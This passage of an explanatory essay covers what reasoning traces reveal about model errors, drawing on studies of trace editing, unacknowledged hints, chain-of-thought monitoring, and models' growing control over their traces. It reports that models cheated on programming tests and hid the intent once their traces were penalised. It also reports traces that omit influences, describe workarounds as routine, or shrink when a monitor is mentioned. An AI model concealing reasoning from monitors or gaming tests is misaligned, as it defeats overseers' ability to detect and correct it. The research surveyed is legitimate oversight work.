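Reading traces takes a long time. If a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, an average DeltaBench trace takes 14 minutes and one of 20,000 tokens takes about an hour. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens, and each million would take 52 hours. If all 1,300 transcripts were one million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 working years just to read them.

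The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI provided, or roughly $300 per transcript, although the sum also covered the analysis of the messages. The models produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but METR could not have finished the work in six days without the models.

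GPT-5.6 Sol also had a kind of conflict of interest in its analysis, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, concluded that there are still no good methods for overseeing such large groups of agents.

A developer with only one failed run to diagnose can have a model suggest a few suspicious steps and then read those closely. But the TRAVERSE results mean that the real mistake will often be in a step the model didn't suggest.

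Privacy concerns add work when a developer wants to share traces. An agent's transcript records what it read as well as what it wrote, which can include passwords, customer files and personal messages. During the Hugging Face attack, agents obtained working login credentials and private database records and passed them to one another. Publishing those transcripts unedited would risk exposing this material again. Someone first has to find and remove it from texts that are already too long to read, and a careless deletion could remove the line that explains what the agent did wrong.

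## Whether the error in the trace caused the wrong answer

A developer who finds "25% of 80 is 25" in the shop-price trace has good reason to suspect that line, since everything after it follows from it. But an earlier mistake, such as misreading "25% off" as "25 off", could have caused both the false percentage and the wrong price. In that case, improving the model's percentage calculations would not correct the misreading.

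### Correcting the step

The direct test is to cut the trace off at the wrong line, change the second 25 to 20 and let the model write the rest. If the line caused the mistake, the model should subtract 20, add the tax and reach 66. If it still subtracts 25 and gets 60.50 again, the line was not the cause. On a longer problem, a second wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may use the corrected step and then make a different mistake.

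One continuation from the corrected line proves little, because the model draws its tokens at random. The developer needs many, along with many continuations from the uncorrected line and many restarts from just before it. Suppose the model reaches 66 in 5 of 100 continuations from the wrong line, 60 of 100 restarts and 95 of 100 continuations from the corrected line. The difference between 5 and 60 measures how much the wrong line hurt, and the difference between 60 and 95 measures how much the correction helped beyond removing the wrong line.

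In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran all three versions on 334 competition mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The model compared a failed attempt with a reference solution, picked out the first wrong step and wrote a replacement. It then continued 32 times from each starting point.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
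|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| Just before the wrong step | 31 | 0.073% |
| Just after the wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
| After a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| After a correction written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

The corrections clearly helped, but removing the wrong step without replacing it made almost no difference. The model usually went wrong again when it had a second chance, so these steps were mostly not random slips. The corrections probably worked by adding information from the reference solution to the trace, even though Yang and colleagues discarded any that gave away the final answer. Without the solution, most of the benefit disappeared. Even with it, fewer than 2% of continuations succeeded, so on problems this far beyond a model's ability, fixing the first wrong step rarely leads to a correct answer.

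This test requires feeding an edited trace back into the model, so seeing the trace is not enough. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Customers of closed models would need both the full trace and a way to send back an edited version. They can still reword their prompts, as the Gemini developers did, to check a suspected misreading of the prompt, but this doesn't test a particular step in the trace.

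### Planting an error in a sound trace

Jia and Mu (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took correct step-by-step solutions, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They changed a number or an operation in school mathematics, and in other tasks they made changes such as ruling out the correct option. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

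| Task | Gemma, 9B | Llama, 8B | Reasoning model distilled from R1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On school mathematics, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the error, which its continuations usually didn't mention. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of Gemma's continuations went wrong. Presumably, a model can do a short calculation internally whatever the trace contains, but has to rely on its written results for a long one. Errors near the start of a solution also did more damage than errors near the end.

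The hard-reasoning figure for Gemma is probably too high. Two people rechecked a random sample and put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from Jia and Mu's own labels. That was still higher than the rates for general knowledge (15%) and school mathematics (0%).

Reasoning models recover from planted errors particularly well on problems they can solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had answered correctly. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts or irrelevant text at five points in each trace, and had the model continue eight times. In most settings, the models still answered nearly every problem correctly in more than half of the continuations. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, inserted one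 at a time with some reasoning in between.

Planted errors may be easier to recover from than a model's own. Expressions of doubt such as "Wait" became much more common just after the insertions, which suggests that the models detected something unusual. A model's own misconception may not trigger the same response. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's first step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too. That doesn't prove that the first step caused the wrong answer, since a hard question can cause both errors.

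In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, accuracy fell most consistently when another model reworded the trace without changing its meaning. The rewording had removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same overconfident style. A developer testing the shop-price trace should therefore change only the wrong number, because rewording the rest could itself change the answer.

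### Right answers from wrong steps

The artificial school problems that Puduppully and colleagues used let researchers count how often a faulty trace still comes with a right answer. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems that needed up to 15 operations, always with valid worked solutions, and tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. A program checked whether each step used the right quantities, whether those quantities had already appeared, whether the arithmetic was correct and whether the trace ended with the quantity the question asked for.

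| Operations needed | Answers that were correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last figure represents 750 traces. The program could not parse 352 of them, so some may have been faulty in form more than in reasoning. Another 377 used the wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of these, the substitution did not change the value, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are unusually common here because the problems use arithmetic modulo 23, in which every result is one of only 23 numbers. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in the traces of large commercial models.

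As problems went beyond what the model had trained on, a right answer became weaker evidence of a sound trace. Selecting training traces by their final answers alone will therefore let through more bad traces on hard problems.

An invalid trace was a useful but far from conclusive sign of a wrong answer. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces came with a right answer, as did 32% of the invalid ones. Puduppully and colleagues did not test whether the model relied on the steps it wrote, so these figures show how often valid traces and right answers occur together, but not whether errors in the trace caused the wrong answers.

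### Influences that the trace leaves out

Some causes of a wrong answer don't appear in the trace as a wrong step. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that option. When a model gave the hinted answer, another model checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the wrong option but no mention of the hint that had led the model to choose it.

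*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them newer. Written hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and compared its verdicts with those of a method that searched for keywords first and sent unclear cases to three other models.

| Developer | Model | Acknowledged the hint, keywords first | Acknowledged the hint, Claude as judge |
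|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| Ai2 | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Ai2 | OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| StepFun | Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
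| Baidu | ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ByteDance | Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in the older study and 74.8% in the newer one, with Claude as judge. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Because the results depend so much on the test, the higher rates in the newer study can't show that models have become more open about their reasons.

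The rate at which traces acknowledged hints also depended on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access, 53.9% for those that cited an expert, and lowest, at 35.5%, when the model was told it had chosen the same answer before. A developer reading traces would therefore be more likely to miss the influence of a cited expert or a supposed earlier answer than that of unauthorised access.

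Even so, the traces mentioned the hint much more often than the final answers did. In a rougher keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but the prompt asked them to select one option, so they had little reason to discuss the hint there. Either way, someone who read only the answer would usually have seen no sign that the hint was involved.

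*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omission as proof that a trace is unfaithful, since no short narrative can include everything a network computes. That is a fair objection to the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help a developer whose trace leaves out the cause of an error. Researchers also fairly often assume that traces explain answers. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

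### What a monitor gains from the trace

Traces look more useful in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In these tests, a second model, the monitor, reads what the first model wrote and predicts something about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint, which theorem it applied or whether it cheated on a programming task. OpenAI built 13 such evaluations, covering 24 environments.

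The score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is

score = (share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

OpenAI compared monitors that read the trace with monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. It tested its own reasoning models, including GPT-5 Thinking and o4-mini, and three models from other developers whose full traces it could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small Qwen model distilled from R1. Monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting. With o4-mini, the monitor's predictions also improved faster with added reasoning time when it could read the trace. Models that wrote longer traces were generally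 easier to monitor.

Scores were very low on the evaluation that tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This fits Young's finding that traces often don't mention social pressure.

OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor, but less when it had only the model's reply and not the new trace behind it. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a similar problem. Researchers added to a model's trace a reason for leaving out an expected name, such as Einstein, and tested whether its answers would acknowledge the influence. They tended not to. Asking a model why it went wrong is therefore a poor substitute for testing the suspected cause.

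Predicting a model's behavior from its trace is easier than finding what caused that behavior. If a trace contains a plan to fake a test result, a monitor can correctly report cheating even if the model would have cheated without writing the plan down. OpenAI's results are good evidence that traces help people notice what a model is doing, but weaker evidence that a particular line caused a particular mistake.

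Developers outside OpenAI now use these evaluations too, and open traces make comparisons easier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because that open-weight model exposes its full chain of thought.

### Tasks the model can't do without the steps

*Reasoning for No Reason* points out a weakness in the hint experiments: a model can copy the hinted answer without any written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the known failures of monitoring came from tasks like this, where the trace could justify an answer the model had already reached. If a task is too hard to solve without writing the steps down, the model has to rely on those steps to reach its answer, and a reader can learn from them. METR made the same case that year.

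The artificial school problems support the first half of this argument. Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model to answer without writing a trace. It solved every problem of up to four operations, but only 58% of those with ten and 25% of those with fifteen. The model with traces solved nearly all of them, so it must have depended heavily on its traces for the longer problems.

But a model can need its trace and still leave out something that influenced it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had open-weight models diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. They then removed one detail from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.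 The share of correct diagnoses that depended on that detail is at least

R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with

where the two values of p are the rates of correct diagnosis with and without the detail. If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, sex influenced at least 20% of its correct diagnoses. A trace that reflects the main influences should then mention using it at least that often.

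For Qwen3-8B, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in these cases, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. These factors almost never appeared as reasons in the traces. In a second medical dataset, the influence of sex and age also appeared in the traces far too rarely.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether the detail could be influencing the answer at the end, after the trace was written. They took traces written without the detail, kept them fixed and added the detail just as the model settled on an answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the writing of the trace, where the detail changed the steps without being mentioned in them. This weakens the hope that a hiring tool's trace would expose its bias, because the tool's answer could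 depend on every step in the trace without the trace mentioning the detail that biased those steps.

The models had at most 31 billion parameters, and using a patient's sex in a diagnosis can be legitimate. Bürger and colleagues still expect traces to be informative when dealing with the factor itself takes many reasoning steps. A complicated plan to deceive someone should therefore be easier to see in a trace than a slight preference for one group of patients.

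### Which faults a trace can explain

These results are compatible because a trace is informative about a fault when the model had to write out the reasoning that contains it, as it does for a long calculation but not for a slight bias. The two kinds of fault also need different tests.

| Suspected fault | Value of the trace as evidence | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure in a long calculation | Good | Correct the figure and let the model continue |
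| Misread instruction | Good if the trace spells out the misreading | Reword the instruction |
| Search abandoned too early on a hard task | Fairly good | Resume from the point where the model gave up |
| Wrong step on an easy question | Weak | Ask for the answer without a trace |
| Hint, flattery or bias | Weak if the trace doesn't mention it | Remove it from the prompt and compare many answers |

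The abandoned search has the least direct support. In the baseball question from the ReasonDiag study, R1 skipped a comparison. If R1 could make that comparison only in writing, skipping it probably explains the failure. But the candidate might also have been wrong, so it would be worth making R1 continue from that point to see whether skipping the comparison caused the wrong answer.

A trace that mentions an influence such as a hint is much more useful for diagnosis than one that doesn't. If a model writes that it will choose an option because a professor recommends it, the developer can test whether the recommendation caused the answer. But the professor's remark may have decided the answer even if the trace contains only arguments about the subject.

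The shop-price problem is one of the easy questions, so a capable model could probably ignore the false percentage and still reach 66, as Gemma usually did after planted errors in school mathematics. The answer of exactly 60.50 suggests that the cause was either the false line or a misreading that led to it. To tell which, the developer has to change the 25 to 20 and see what the model subtracts.

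## Whether showing traces would make them less informative

A trace helps with diagnosis only if the model keeps writing down what matters. One argument for hiding traces is that publishing them would make models stop doing this. OpenAI gave a short version of the argument in 2024, and the full version has four steps.

1. People who read published traces complain about mistakes, rudeness or unsafe content.
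2. Developers respond by training the model to write more acceptable traces.
3. A model trained this way leaves things out of its trace but behaves much as before.
4. Its traces are then of little use for finding out what went wrong.

The main risk of tidying traces is that errors become harder to diagnose. A tidied trace might still work well for training a small model, and readers might even trust it more.

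### What readers complain about

Raw traces contain things people could object to. Anthropic warned in 2025 that the visible thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be colder than its answers and sometimes wrong. Even summaries can be rude. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, a developer describes asking Gemini for the capital of France as a quick test and being amused when the thought summary included "Seriously? That's basic geography."

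The louder complaints on Google's forum, in *Massive Regression*, were about losing the raw traces. But developers' reactions are a poor guide to the general public's, and a bank might object if its customers read "Seriously?" in a trace.

The lines in a trace that offend people may also be the useful ones. A penalty for rudeness could remove the frank remarks that Gemini's developers valued, including the only mention of a user's mistake.

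### What happens when training penalises a trace

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave the first demonstration in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. Another model, GPT-4o, read the traces, and the reasoning model lost reward when its trace revealed an intention to cheat. The reasoning model kept cheating at a significant rate but learned to keep the intention out of its trace.

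Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's trace. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

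If those two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, the penalty would have reduced shortcuts by about 46% overall but increased silent ones by over three quarters. Out of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model discussed about 89 and took 11 silently. A 61% fall leaves about 35 discussed shortcuts, so there must be about 20 silent ones to make up 36.4% of the new total. If the percentages are instead shares of all attempts, silent shortcuts appeared in 25 more of every 100 attempts. In either case, someone who relied on the trace would have thought the model had improved more than it had.

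In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during reinforcement learning for some of its models, it had accidentally let the grader, which awards the reward, see the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* accepts that OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge, easily measured effect. The evidence is consistent with access to the traces having made no substantial difference to the rewards or to what the models learned. But the effect on the grader could also have been too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect and still strong enough to seriously damage the traces.

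The scoring formula that DeepSeek used for R1 shows how that could happen. Suppose a model solves a problem in all 16 of its attempts and mentions a shortcut in four of them. The grader gives those four a reward of 0.99 and the rest 1. The average reward drops by only 0.0025, which is easy to miss. But the formula divides by the standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the four attempts that mention the shortcut score −1.73 and the other twelve +0.58. The scores would be the same if those four attempts had been wrong.

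The same penalty changes a score by only about 0.02 when half the attempts fail anyway, so its effect depends heavily on how often the model gets everything right. OpenAI may also score attempts differently. The example supports Redwood Research's caution, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's accident did any harm.

### Whether display leads developers to train traces

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer that both published its traces and trained them to be acceptable. Its R1 paper describes rewarding the model for keeping its trace in one language, which slightly lowered performance but made the trace easier for people to read. In the final stage of training, DeepSeek also judged whole responses, including the traces, for harmful content.

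Any damage is hard to see. In Young's test with hints, R1 acknowledged the hints at the fifth-highest rate among 12 models. A fairer test would compare R1 with a copy that had not been trained this way. Rewarding a model for using one language is also much less likely to teach it to conceal its reasoning than penalizing it for admitting to a shortcut. The check for harmful content is more worrying, because a model can pass it by leaving out a harmful thought.

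Other developers have published traces without training them in this way. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it said it had not directly supervised the models' chains of thought. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes later models that sort content according to a written policy and also provide full traces. Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to Claude 3.7's visible thinking.

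Anthropic and Google both later replaced raw traces with summaries. They may have had several reasons, but the change shows that a company embarrassed by its traces can summarize them, which is easier than retraining the model. A law requiring full display would rule out that option, so the argument that showing traces makes them less informative applies more strongly to compulsory display than to voluntary display.

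Hiding traces doesn't prevent this kind of training either. OpenAI had never shown users the full traces of its closed models, yet its grader read them by accident. Google had stopped showing raw thoughts more than a year before it described its own mistake. A rule about training protects traces, and a developer can follow it whether or not the public can read them. In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says "we avoid training directly against our monitors" and urges other companies to keep reasoning transparent.

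A developer that wants to show some of the reasoning but fears complaints can filter or summarise the trace before readers see it. If readers object to a rude line, the developer adjusts the filter or summariser without changing the reasoning model. The developer, and any researchers it gives access to, can still use the unedited trace to diagnose errors.

This works only if readers' reactions stay out of the reasoning model's training. Suppose a customer sees a correct answer with a rude trace above it and clicks "thumbs down". If the developer uses such ratings as a reward, it penalises the trace without meaning to, much as OpenAI's grader might have done. Filtering the text reduces the problem, but a customer may still react to whatever gets through. The developer could instead collect ratings only from people who saw the answer alone, or let people open the trace only after they have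 rated the answer.

Even a strict rule would not remove all indirect pressure. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training it to write polite, confident answers might change its traces too. Thezvi suggests this pressure as one possible reason traces are becoming harder to monitor.

### How well models can control their traces

Showing traces might also make them less informative without any training, if a model can write something different when it knows people will read it. Anthropic raised a related worry in 2025, that a model might learn during training that its thoughts would be shown and start to hide some of them. The seriousness of the risk depends on how much control models have over what they write in a trace.

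In March 2026, models seemed to have very little control over their traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Frontier models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then continued to break it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote that it had already used it, and then used it four more times.

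The same models had success rates of 37.8% to 69.3% when they had to control their final answers, so the instructions themselves were not too hard. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control of the trace by at most four percentage points. Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. In one of Ai2's OLMo models, reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold.

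The highest and lowest scores that The Decoder reports both belong to models whose developers showed their full traces. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the instructions 36.1% of the time, and R1 followed them 0.1% of the time. Two models are too few to be conclusive, but these results don't suggest that showing traces by itself leads to control.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better at these tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares traces of similar length, because short ones are easier to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

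Astra could alternate capital and small letters throughout a physics calculation. When asked not to think about a history question in its trace, it instead described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug by the window, and still answered correctly. On the same question, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used their traces to discuss whether they had to obey, and named the answer while doing so.

Astra's traces can also change when it learns that something will read them. In one OpenAI test, telling it that a monitor was present sometimes led it to write a disproportionately short trace, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. The researchers had instructed it to attack a computer system in that test, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, but it makes Anthropic's old worry less speculative. A developer can avoid mentioning a reader in the prompt, but it can't easily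 keep a model from learning that people read traces, because public discussion of the subject is likely to end up in training data.

A model that can follow instructions about its trace doesn't necessarily intend to deceive. Inc. Russia, reporting on a study that OpenAI published in November 2026, says that in some tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI's researchers therefore treat control as an indirect indicator of risk.

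### Why hidden traces are becoming less informative

OpenAI has kept the full traces of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from its users, yet Astra's traces reveal less than Sol's about what the model did. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to length. Astra writes shorter traces, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and more of its traces are empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when the researchers compared only longer traces, matched for length.

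It remained in two tests, one about destructive actions and one using health questions. In the health test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. A developer would have the same trouble with these traces as with those that left out the professor's hint.

Astra was also vaguer about cheating on impossible programming tasks, often describing a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol had written more explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint. But Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, so people who read only the answers were slightly better informed.

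Direct grading of the traces is probably not the cause, since OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant pressure of that kind. OpenAI found instead that greater control over traces went together with a greater ability to do tasks without any trace. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks Astra can do without writing steps down may have become about ten times longer. A model that can work out the shop price internally doesn't need to write that 25% of 80 is 20, and if it writes that step anyway, a reader can't learn much from it.

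The November study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra finds more than one cause for the loss of transparency. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI links it to growing capability, the models' architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. Saving computing power is partly a commercial choice. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which adds up over millions of requests.

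The November study's findings on architecture need not contradict the system card, in which OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its traces. If an architecture lets a model do more work without writing, its traces can become less informative, but the model doesn't necessarily get better at following instructions about them.

Astra uses looped transformers, which do more computation for each token by running the same layers of the network several times. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own traces than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the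 AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping traces monitorable.

OpenAI's December 2025 paper on monitorability warned that changes in training, data and scale might make traces less useful to monitors. The decline has continued since Astra's release. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, praises OpenAI's openness about the problem but argues that the company seems to play down how much monitorability has already been lost.

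OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. One alternative it is studying is monitoring a network's internal activity directly. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model, so fully displayed traces could become less and less informative to them even if no developer ever trained traces to please readers.
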